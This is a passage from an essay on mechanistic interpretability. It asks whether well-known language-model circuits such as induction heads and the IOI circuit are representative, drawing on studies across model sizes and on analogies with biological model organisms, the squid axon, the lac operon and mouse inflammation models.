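*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* used a fairer rule in one experiment, taking the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85. The results suggested that some spelling tasks had needed fewer than 2.5% of the edges in Qwen3-8B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied only the frequency of the tokens, and Pythia-1.4b's circuits for copying rare tokens contained 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for very common ones. This difference was small, but the rare tokens were also hardly more difficult for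 the model, since it copied both kinds accurately.

Rai and colleagues have built prompts that would allow a better test. Their task is to recall which object is in which box, and the number of boxes can vary from two to eight, so the number of possibilities rises while the form of the question stays the same. If researchers found the smallest circuit that reached a fixed faithfulness for each number of boxes, they could separate the effect of difficulty from that of wording. There is some evidence that natural-language tasks have larger circuits than algorithmic ones, but no reliable estimate yet of how quickly circuits grow as tasks get harder.

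### How to draw a random sample

None of these studies sampled language model behaviour at random. The benchmark's designers deliberately chose a mixture of tasks and wanted models that could already do them well. MMLU and the science questions are exam questions with single-letter answers. Marks and colleagues came closest because they began with ordinary text, but the grouping method they adapted was designed for tokens that a model already predicts well, so it leaves out errors and half-learned abilities.

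Researchers could pick positions at random from a large collection of ordinary text or user requests and try to explain the model's prediction at each one. Before seeing any results, they would set the ablation method, the time allowed for each case, and the standard for calling a circuit both faithful and understandable. To avoid choosing a convenient wrong answer each time, they could compare the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token with the model's. People who had not built the circuits would judge the explanations, and the researchers would publish every case, including the failures.

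Researchers would also need to know how often their method misses a tidy mechanism that exists. They could estimate this by mixing in models with known circuits, such as those that Tracr compiles, though these are much simpler than trained language models.

Even 100 randomly chosen predictions would improve on what is known now. If 10 of them had clean circuits, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 5% to 18%. That would be enough to reject the claim that half of the model's predictions have clean circuits the chosen method can detect.

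Such a sample would consist largely of common words and punctuation, because most text does. It would estimate the share of predictions with clean circuits, which could differ from the share of behaviours because a few simple behaviours might account for most predictions. To estimate the share of behaviours, researchers would have to group predictions by behaviour before sampling, and the result would depend on how narrowly they defined each behaviour.

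## Do the same circuits appear in other and larger models?

Researchers do not have a random sample of behaviours, so the best argument that the famous circuits are representative is that similar ones appear in many models. If image models of different designs all learn curve detectors, and language models of every size learn induction heads, these mechanisms are unlikely to be peculiar to one network. Researchers could then trace a circuit in a small model such as GPT-2 small, where the work is easier, and know what to look for in a much bigger one. And if a model used the same heads for many tasks, explaining one task would explain much of how it does the others.

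### Curve detectors in other image models

Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in every non-trivial image model they had examined carefully, but they had tested them much more thoroughly in InceptionV1 than in any other model. Curve detectors vary even within InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* describes them in four successive layers, and those in the layer before mixed3b also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. So finding a curve neuron in another network doesn't show that the network has a family of curve detectors as clean as the well-known one in mixed3b.

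*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extended one of the InceptionV1 tests to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention instead of convolution to move information between them. The paper used drawn curves at many angles and curvatures, and plotted the strongest response of each curve-detecting feature at each angle. This is good evidence that curve detection does not depend on InceptionV1's architecture. But because the test used drawn curves, it doesn't show how much of these features' activity on photographs comes from curves.

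The structure that recurs across models may be a loop of curve orientations rather than a set of ten neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined InceptionV1 with a method that groups several directions into one block, and found a single block that stayed active for curves of every orientation. Within the block, the orientations form a closed loop. On this account, each curve neuron and each sparse autoencoder feature covers one stretch of the loop. Another network could represent the same loop with a different number of neurons, or with none that detect a single orientation, in which case researchers looking for individual curve neurons would miss it.

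### Induction heads in models of many sizes

Researchers can look for induction heads in any model whose attention patterns they can inspect. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined them by behaviour, using a test on repeated random tokens. Wang and colleagues later ran a similar test on GPT-2 small. Olsson and colleagues chose a behavioural definition because reading the mechanism from the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. The test therefore shows that a head in a large model behaves like those in the toy models, but not that it works the same way.

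Induction heads are common across models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that the heads formed abruptly in every model with more than one layer. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* reports a small set of heads with strong induction behaviour in OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counted the attention heads that perform induction in five models. The last model in the table is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

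| Model | Heads in the induction circuit | All attention heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3–6 | 144 | 2–4% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 11 | 384 | 3% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 3 | 128 | 2% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 3 | 256 | 1% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion (1 billion active) | 4 | 256 | 2% |

The number of heads does not grow in step with model size, though the count depends on where researchers set the threshold, as the range for GPT-2 shows. The 410-million-parameter model may have the highest count because the researchers screened every head.

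### The IOI circuit during training and at other sizes

The IOI circuit is a chain of several kinds of head, so checking for it takes more work. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this for *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 snapshots of each one during training. They studied four tasks:

- IOI
- predicting a later year
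- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"
- choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence such as "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't"

They measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. In each snapshot, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

Models of different sizes tended to learn a task after training on about the same amount of text, and the relevant heads appeared at about the same time. But the heads performing a given function changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the task.

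To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI circuit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model. It had the steps familiar from GPT-2 small. They then calculated how much of each step the expected heads accounted for:

share of a step = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating everything that could influence that step

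The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. They stayed fairly stable after the circuit formed and were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. This is the best evidence that the IOI algorithm occurs outside GPT-2 small. Other mechanisms may also contribute, since a share of 60% means that 40% of the measured effect came from components outside the expected classes.

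Some details did change with model size. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, while those in the larger models did. Circuits for all four tasks tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9. A diagram from a small model may therefore show the right steps but understate how many components carry them out in a larger one.

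Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could do, and warned that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms. They tested the algorithm's stability only for IOI, and all their models came from one family with the same architecture and training data. So they showed that one simple algorithm persists across a roughly 18-fold increase in model size when little else changes.

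### Two tasks, mostly the same heads

A circuit could recur in every model and still help us understand only its own task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) addressed this worry in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared IOI with a task in which the model reads that a table holds, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Small does the colour task poorly, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times as large.

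They first looked for the IOI circuit in the larger model and found every class of head that Wang and colleagues had described. The clearest difference was in the negative name movers, which work against the right name in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 Medium, the one active negative head attends only to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's score, and it contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. Tigges and colleagues found that the corresponding heads in Pythia also help the model choose the right name. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small may therefore be the least typical part of the original circuit.

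The circuit for coloured objects is similar. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. Between these two steps, what Merullo and colleagues call content-gatherer heads collect information from the question and direct the mover heads' attention to the right tokens, whereas the S-inhibition heads in IOI direct it away from the wrong ones.

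When the researchers kept the most important heads for each task, the two circuits contained 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. Four were only in the IOI circuit and three only in the coloured objects circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two.

An experiment by Merullo and colleagues supported the comparison. GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active on the task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of singling out the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more as it does in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. The researchers used an explanation of one task to improve the model's performance on another, which is stronger evidence than a list of shared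 heads.

Merullo and colleagues chose the second task because they suspected it needed a similar process, so the 78% overlap doesn't estimate how much two arbitrary tasks share. They point out that the circuit for predicting a later year has essentially no overlap with IOI in GPT-2 small. Counting shared heads also doesn't show what signals those heads receive, and these can differ even between two IOI prompts. Merullo and colleagues have shown that IOI belongs to a wider group of tasks in which a model selects one item from a list and copies it, but the size of that group is unknown.

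### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues made the much broader claim that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, including by picking up a new task from examples in the prompt. An induction head might, for instance, match words with similar meanings as well as identical words. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the induction test on random tokens and also helped translate between languages or match abstract patterns.

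"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap widened suddenly, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss), during the same part of training in which induction heads formed. The paper also tested an altered architecture that needs only one layer to form an induction head. One-layer models ordinarily show little in-context learning, but they acquired it with this change. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced the gap.

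Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, and the table gives their overall grades.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong | Strong | Medium |
| They contribute most of it | Strong | Medium | Medium, based on correlation |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for its full-scale models, because the compute required rises steeply with model size. It also notes that the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is stronger for the moment when the heads form than for the end of training, since other mechanisms could develop in between.

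Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found what looks like such a mechanism. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. If the examples in a prompt pair words with their opposites, the function-vector heads produce something like an instruction to give the opposite. When researchers add this output to a run without useful examples, the model often still does the task.

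Yin and Steinhardt looked for function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They shuffled the answers in a prompt to make its examples useless, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The top 2% of heads on this score and the top 2% on an induction score had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. But heads in one group tended to score fairly high on the other measure.

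When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the strongest induction heads, the models became worse at learning from ten examples. But some of those heads also worked as function-vector heads. When they kept the top function-vector heads and ablated other induction heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did from ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had similar effects, and the difference grew with model size.

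This affects how to read earlier results, including those from OPT-66B, where the induction heads overlapped with the heads that were important for particular tasks. Some of those heads may have been important because they also carried function vectors, so the overlap may support Olsson and colleagues less than it seemed to. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a similar control in models with up to a billion parameters, comparing the effect of ablating the most induction-like heads with that of ablating an equal number of random heads.

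Olsson and colleagues made their claim about the drop in loss over a long text, not accuracy on tasks, so Yin and Steinhardt's result does not directly refute it. Measured by the drop in loss, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models with at least 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The original claim looks much weaker for the ability that most people mean by in-context learning, and somewhat better for the drop in loss.

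Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, could still be a stepping stone to the function-vector heads that replace them. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and no heads changed in the other direction. Researchers could test the suggestion by suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still form.

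### Recurrence and prevalence

Evidence that a mechanism appears in many models (recurrence) does not establish that it accounts for much of the computation in each (prevalence). Yin and Steinhardt measured something close to both. Induction scores were similar in small and large models, so the heads recurred, but as the models grew, induction heads that were not also function-vector heads came to contribute little to learning from examples.

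Counting heads does not measure prevalence either, because three heads out of 256 could still have a large effect on a model's predictions. The formation of induction heads, for example, coincides with a visible bump in the loss curve, which averages over all kinds of text. A better measure would be how much the loss on ordinary text rises when researchers ablate only the mechanism. This is largely unknown for name movers. Tigges and colleagues found them in several Pythia models, but noted that nobody had yet characterised what these heads do across a model's whole range of text.

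A narrow test can also make circuits seem to recur more than they do. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the circuits that multilingual models use for subject-verb agreement in different languages. The circuits were most alike when the researchers scored only the choice between two forms of a verb. When they scored more broadly how well the model recovered the right form, the circuits overlapped less and varied more across languages. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models trained on computer code, argues that researchers too often treat universality as a yes-or-no question. The same programming languages had the most in common internally in each model, but how much they shared differed between models.

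There is even less evidence from the most capable commercial models. The studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier traced new behaviours and examined individual heads, but were not designed to check whether the IOI circuit recurs there. Their tools are also poorly suited to the question. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that the connections between features in such a model are too noisy to read across all text at once, which is why each prompt gets a separate graph. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, yet an induction head is defined by its attention pattern. Later work has made some progress on this, but the graphs are still better at showing that a path exists on one prompt than that a general mechanism exists throughout the model.

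### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, trained transformers to have small circuits from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they used mean ablation to remove as much of the network as they could without letting the loss rise above a fixed level.

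The resulting circuits are unusually easy to read. One, with only nine connections, closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The first MLP produces two signals at the opening mark, one showing that it is a quotation mark and the other showing whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model failed on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way, though two models can fail on the same input for different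 reasons.

Gao and colleagues applied the same pruning method to an ordinary, or dense, model, which is free to use all its weights. The dense model had a similar loss on its training text, but its circuits for the same tasks were about 16 times as large as the sparse model's. Dense models therefore do not normally organise their neurons into such small circuits, even for very simple behaviours.

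Sparse models, which are forced to form small, separate circuits, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. In a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. These penalties also suggest that ordinary training does not tend towards such circuits, since the penalties should otherwise be much smaller. Dense models probably gain some of their ability by using the same weights for many purposes. The trade-off at a fixed size is better evidence of this than the figure of 100 to 1,000, which overstates the gain because part of the difference comes from inefficient training and from software that cannot take advantage of the zeros.

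If superposition is the main reason that dense models are hard to read, a dense model may be a compressed version of a larger sparse one, with similar circuits packed into fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense models share recurring circuit patterns at every scale. As a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translated activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These results show that the dense model represents similar information in a form researchers can alter, but not that it has the same connections. Both examples also used four-layer models and signals that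 the researchers picked by hand.

Gao and colleagues also selected their tasks by familiar criteria, and they chose the three circuits they examined in detail partly because they looked simple. Even so, parts of the more complicated circuits remained spread over several components that also had other functions. The researchers had not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they acknowledged that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

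A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had an explanation that passed the researchers' tests. This was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m, one of the smallest language models that circuit researchers study.

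## Does biology's use of model organisms justify learning from a few clean examples?

Biologists learned much of what they know about heredity from fruit flies, bacteria and mice, a tiny and unrepresentative sample of living things. Similarly, some interpretability researchers hope to learn about language models in general by studying a few networks, such as GPT-2 small, in great depth. Some findings from laboratory species turned out to hold very widely and others did not, so the comparison is useful only if we know why.

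### Why biologists choose the species they do

In biology, a model organism is a species that researchers study intensively to learn about other species. AI safety researchers use the term differently, for a model deliberately trained to misbehave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the biological category became official in 2000, when the US National Institutes of Health published a list that included the mouse, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and a species of roundworm.

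In *What's So Special about Model Organisms?* (2011), the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli distinguished model organisms from the many other species that biologists experiment on. On their account, a model organism has a representational scope (the range of species its results are meant to cover) and a representational target (the set of features it stands in for). The fruit fly is broad in both respects. In *Model Organisms* (2020), they also stress the research community around a species. Stock centres, shared databases and standard strains help researchers combine separate results about the same animal.

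Biologists often choose a species just because one accessible feature makes it convenient for studying a particular problem. The physiologist August Krogh proposed in 1929 that many problems have some animal that is the most convenient for studying them. Krogh and Christian Bohr used tortoises to study breathing because a tortoise's windpipe branches high in the neck, which let them examine each lung separately. Philosophers now call such a species a Krogh organism. Researchers seldom build lasting resources around a Krogh organism, and they don't usually generalise from it as they do from the fly.

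Biologists also choose the standard species partly for convenience. In a textbook passage that the encyclopedia quotes in *Model Organisms and Manipulation*, the developmental biologist Jonathan Slack explains that each of the six standard animals in his field has particular experimental advantages. Jessica Bolker's *Model Systems in Developmental Biology* (1995) argued that these practical criteria make the sample biased as well as small, because they favour species that develop quickly and along a fixed course whatever their surroundings. This bias affects biologists' views of how development works, and someone who has studied only such species could easily underestimate how much the environment matters.

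Breeders also standardise laboratory strains by removing most of their natural variation, so that experiments give the same result everywhere. In a review for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Bolker objected that this severely limits what we can learn from the animals about humans, who vary greatly and live in many different environments. Some researchers now put variation back, for example by exposing laboratory mice to ordinary microbes. The fixed templates of the IOI study similarly make results more consistent but limit what we can learn about how models process more varied text.

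Clark, Hutchinson and Garland object in *The Anti-Krogh Principle* that strict use of Krogh's rule would leave the vast majority of species unstudied. In 2010, only a quarter of the articles in the journal *Genetics* used species outside the standard set, but they accounted for three quarters of the journal's biodiversity.

### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a substance causes cancer in rats, and we want to know whether it does so in people. The simplest policy is to assume it does unless we know of a relevant difference between rats and people. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this "simple induction" in his book *Across the Boundaries*. As Sean Trott explains in *Escaping the Extrapolator's Circle*, the policy perversely makes the inference seem more justified the less we know about the two species, because we are aware of fewer differences.

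We could instead require evidence that the same mechanism operates in both species, but this leads to what Steel called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers use rats because they can't run the experiment on people. If they knew enough about the human mechanism to show that it matched the rat's, they might not need the rats.

His answer was comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of steps in the animal, then compare the two species only at the steps where they are most likely to differ. They can skip some early steps if any important difference there would have to show up at a later one.

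Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them had higher rates of liver cancer, but that correlation could have had another cause, and testing the poisons on people would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poisons very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as the cells of exposed rats. On this evidence, rats were a better model for humans than mice were.

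Rats and mice are equally closely related to humans, so ancestry alone could not have settled the question. The researchers also had to know that metabolism was likely to differ between species. Trott notes that one successful example doesn't show how widely the method works, and he suspects that many extrapolations in biology and social science are premature.

### The squid giant axon

A neuron sends impulses along a fibre called an axon. Most human axons are a few thousandths of a millimetre thick or less, but the squid has some that are up to about a millimetre thick, which help it to escape from predators. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley could thread an electrode inside one. They used a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across the axon's membrane at a chosen value and measures the current needed to keep it there. By changing the voltage and the amount of sodium outside the axon, they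 separated the current carried by sodium from the current carried by potassium. In 1952 they combined their measurements in an equation:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

*V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is any current applied from outside. The other three terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium and a small leak. In each term, *g* is the conductance when the route is fully open, and *E* is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the routes are open.

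When the voltage rises, *m* increases quickly, so sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. Then *h* falls, which shuts off the sodium, and *n* rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down. This rise and fall is the nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted the equation to axons held at fixed voltages, but they also used it to calculate the speed of a free impulse. They got 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

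Within about a decade, other researchers had adapted the equations to frog nerve and heart muscle. The general form carried over, but the details did not. Many mammalian neurons, for example, have several more kinds of ion channel. The equations also describe how an impulse arises and travels, but don't explain what a brain does with it.

The squid axon is a standard example of a Krogh organism, which biologists don't normally generalise from. It was still a good guide to other nerves, for two reasons. Physiologists already knew that impulses were common to animal nerves, so they were explaining a shared phenomenon. And an axon's thickness has little effect on how its membrane produces an impulse, so choosing a thick one did not bias the answer.

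Some of the choices behind the famous circuits, such as requiring a one-token answer, were probably just as harmless. Choosing a task whose algorithm researchers could guess was not harmless, because it favours clean circuits. The IOI circuit is therefore poor evidence that circuits are usually clean, just as the squid axon, which biologists chose for its thickness, is poor evidence of how thick axons usually are.

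### The lac operon

In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how the gut bacterium *E. coli* avoids making enzymes for digesting lactose when there is none. The genes for these enzymes sit next to one another, and the cell reads them as a single unit, called an operon. A repressor protein binds to the DNA beside them and blocks the reading. When lactose is present, a substance made from it attaches to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA. Biologists later found an activator protein that helps turn the genes on when glucose, the bacterium's preferred sugar, is scarce.

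Monod liked to say that what was true of *E. coli* was true of the elephant. He was right that both have genes for proteins that control other genes by binding to particular stretches of DNA, and biologists have found such proteins in every kind of cell. But operons, which are common in bacteria, are rare in animals. An animal cell also packs its DNA around other proteins, which affects which genes it can read, and a single gene may respond to many control regions, some of them far away. From the lac operon, a biologist could have predicted that elephants have proteins that control genes, but not how those proteins and the DNA they bind work together.

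The lac operon also influenced what biologists were ready to believe, which is the danger Kuhn saw in exemplars. Ellis Englesberg found that the *E. coli* genes for digesting another sugar, arabinose, need a protein to switch them on. His colleagues were slow to accept this, partly because the lac operon had led them to expect repressors.

The evidence on IOI shows a similar division between parts and arrangement. Induction heads and name movers recur across language models, but GPT-2 small's negative name movers have counterparts in other models that do the opposite job.

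### Mouse models of human inflammation

By 2013, researchers had run nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs to block inflammation in critically ill patients, and all had failed. Mice were important in choosing drug candidates, so in *Genomic Responses in Mouse Models Poorly Mimic Human Inflammatory Diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) checked how closely changes in mouse gene activity matched those in humans. They used blood samples from 167 people with severe injuries, 244 people with burns, and four volunteers given a low dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison that causes inflammation. Each condition had a matching mouse experiment with 16 treated animals and 16 controls.

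They listed the genes whose activity changed at least twofold in any of the human conditions, and 4,918 of these had a mouse counterpart in the data. They compared the size of each gene's largest change in the two species using the squared correlation, or R², which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. Human burns and human injuries matched closely, with an R² of 0.91. No human condition had an R² above 0.09 with any mouse model. Between 47% and 63% of the genes changed in the same direction in both species, and chance would give 50%.

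Takao and Miyakawa (2014), in *Genomic Responses in Mouse Models Greatly Mimic Human Inflammatory Diseases*, reanalysed the same data and came to the opposite conclusion. The main difference was that they compared only genes whose activity had changed significantly in both species.

| | Seok and colleagues | Takao and Miyakawa |
|---|---|---|
| Genes compared | Changed in at least one human condition | Changed in both the human and the mouse condition |
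| Measure | Squared correlation of the sizes of change | Correlation of ranks, not squared |
| Result between humans and mice | 0.00 to 0.09 | 0.43 to 0.68 |
| Genes changing in the same direction | 47% to 63% | 77% to 93% |

Part of the gap comes from squaring. Takao and Miyakawa's correlations would be between 0.18 and 0.46 if squared, which is still well above 0.09. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of genes. Suppose 1,000 genes respond to burns in humans, but only 200 of them respond in mice, and 160 of those 200 change in the same direction in both species. The other 800 fluctuate randomly in mice, so about 400 of them change in the same direction as in humans by chance. The rate of agreement is then 56% across all 1,000 genes, but 80% across the 200 that respond in both species.

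Both figures would be correct. The 80% is also a real finding, because choosing genes that change in both species does not ensure that they change in the same direction. But researchers can use this filter only if they already know which genes respond in humans, which is the extrapolator's circle again. Seok and colleagues came closer to the situation of someone with only mouse data when they started with the genes that responded in mice. The correlations for the mouse models rose only slightly, to 0.22 at most.

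A defender of mouse models could reply that the responses shared by both species may involve the basic mechanisms of the disease, and that researchers should look for treatments there. This is plausible but needs to be tested separately. Seok and colleagues also mentioned several features of their comparison that might have made mice look worse. The patients' burns covered a median of 53% of the body, compared with 25% for the mice, and all the mice came from one inbred strain. Mice also tolerate inflammation far better than people do. The lethal dose of endotoxin for most strains is 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas a dose more than 100,000 times smaller has reportedly put a person into shock.

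*Defining the Optimal Animal Model for Translational Research* later attributed the contradiction between these two analyses to a lack of standard methods and to subjective choices about which genes to include. *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model Reflects Transcriptional Response in Sepsis Patients* was more favourable to the mouse model, based on mouse cells exposed to endotoxin. The IOI circuit's scores similarly depended on the test. In both fields, a claim that one system resembles another is hard to assess until researchers say which parts they compared and how they chose them.

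### Neurons that electrodes miss

Steel's problem concerns whether a mechanism found in one system also operates in another. The famous circuits also raise the question of whether a well-understood part is typical of the rest of the same system. Neuroscientists have disagreed about this in the case of the primary visual cortex (V1), where most information from the eyes first reaches the cortex.

In work that began in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found V1 neurons that respond to edges and bars at a particular angle. Textbooks came to present these cells as the basis of how V1 works. In 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that this standard account explained roughly 15% of V1. They guessed that typical recordings covered about 40% of the kinds of neuron in the area and that the standard models accounted for somewhat less than 40% of how those neurons respond to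 natural scenes, then multiplied the two figures.

The estimate was rough, but the reasons for expecting a biased sample did not depend on the exact figure. An experimenter lowers an electrode into the brain until it picks up a neuron, and it picks up large and active neurons most easily. Experimenters often search for neurons by showing bars or striped patterns, so neurons that don't respond to these are easy to miss. Theorists then build models to explain the recorded responses.

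In 2006, Shy Shoham, Daniel O'Connor and Ronen Segev reviewed evidence that many neurons fire very rarely, or only in response to very specific stimuli, so ordinary electrodes miss them. They called these "dark neurons", after astronomy's dark matter. Such a neuron might still matter a great deal when it does fire.

Electrodes can miss neurons that seldom fire, but interpretability researchers can read the activation of every neuron in a network they have access to. However, a sparse autoencoder can similarly miss features that are seldom active, and researchers choose which features to explain and which prompts to use. Drawings of curves, like the striped patterns used in vision experiments, get a clear response from neurons tuned to them but don't show what those neurons usually respond to.

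Complete access does make a survey much easier. Neuroscientists have since attempted one with better equipment than Hubel and Wiesel had. In 2020, a team at the Allen Institute published recordings of nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, made while the mice watched patterns, photographs and films. The largest group of neurons did not respond reliably to any of them. The cells Hubel and Wiesel studied were a poor guide to the rest, although this doesn't refute their account of those cells. The survey is a closer precedent than the squid for judging whether the famous circuits are typical of their own networks.

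### What networks have in common instead of ancestry

Sharkey and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers adopt shared research subjects, like biology's model organisms, so that they can check one another's results and build tools on a common foundation. They note that the field has not agreed on its equivalent of the fruit fly. They also warn that poor choices of subject could misdirect the field, and that researchers might learn true facts about network structure that have little practical use.

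GPT-2 small is probably the closest neural network equivalent of the fruit fly so far. Researchers have traced several of its circuits, surveyed its attention heads and worked out what its negative name movers do on ordinary text. In Ankeny and Leonelli's account, knowledge of one organism accumulates in this way. The two-layer transformer in which researchers discovered induction heads is more like a Krogh organism, because they built it to make one kind of computation easy to study.

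Whether one neural network can serve as a model organism for another depends on what the two networks share. Philosophers have doubted that networks can be model organisms at all, mainly because they share no evolutionary history with living things, but that doubt concerns using networks to study animals and people. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, acknowledges major differences between evolved nervous systems and engineered networks, but argues that researchers can look for mechanisms in both by intervening on their parts.

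Neural networks rarely share ancestry. Rats and humans inherited much of their liver chemistry from a common ancestor, but GPT-2 small and Pythia each started from their own random weights. A model made by training an existing one further does inherit its weights, so a circuit in the original is a reasonable first guess for the new model. The guess may be wrong, because training can change what a component does, as it did with a name mover head in one Pythia model.

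A shared architecture limits what networks can compute. Induction heads, for example, normally need at least two layers. But the architecture does not determine which of the many possible mechanisms a deeper model will learn.

Networks trained on similar data can exploit the same patterns. Curves are common in photographs and repeated phrases are common in text, so detecting them helps many networks. The closest biological comparison is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens and a retina, though their common ancestor had no such eye. But the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells in the human eye and behind them in the octopus eye. Similar data is likewise better evidence that another network detects curves than that it does so with the same connections.

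One fruit fly is a good guide to the anatomy of the next because both develop from nearly the same genes. But two neural networks trained by the same method on the same data may learn different algorithms. Different random starting weights could be enough to make one small network add by the Clock procedure and another by the Pizza. Researchers therefore need to examine several networks before they generalise even about a single design.

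The extrapolator's circle is much less of an obstacle for neural networks than for animals. A biologist cannot poison people to check whether they respond as rats do, but a researcher with a model's weights can ablate any part of it and then restore it. Tigges and colleagues did something close to comparative process tracing when they checked larger models for the steps of one Pythia model's IOI circuit. Outside researchers mostly cannot run such tests on commercial models whose weights are secret.

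However, Steel's shortcut is harder to use on networks. It assumes that a difference at an early step shows up later, but backup heads can hide the loss of an earlier component, and different algorithms can produce the same answer. Toxicologists also had good reason to look for differences in metabolism, whereas researchers comparing two networks seldom know in advance which step is likely to differ.

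*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory of how training shapes networks could help interpretability researchers explain a network's mechanisms by the process that produced them, as evolution helps biologists explain organisms. No existing theory comes close to this for large language models. Clock addition would be a fair early test, since a good theory should predict which procedure a network will learn before anyone examines its weights.

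## Did harmless toy behaviours prepare researchers for safety-relevant ones?

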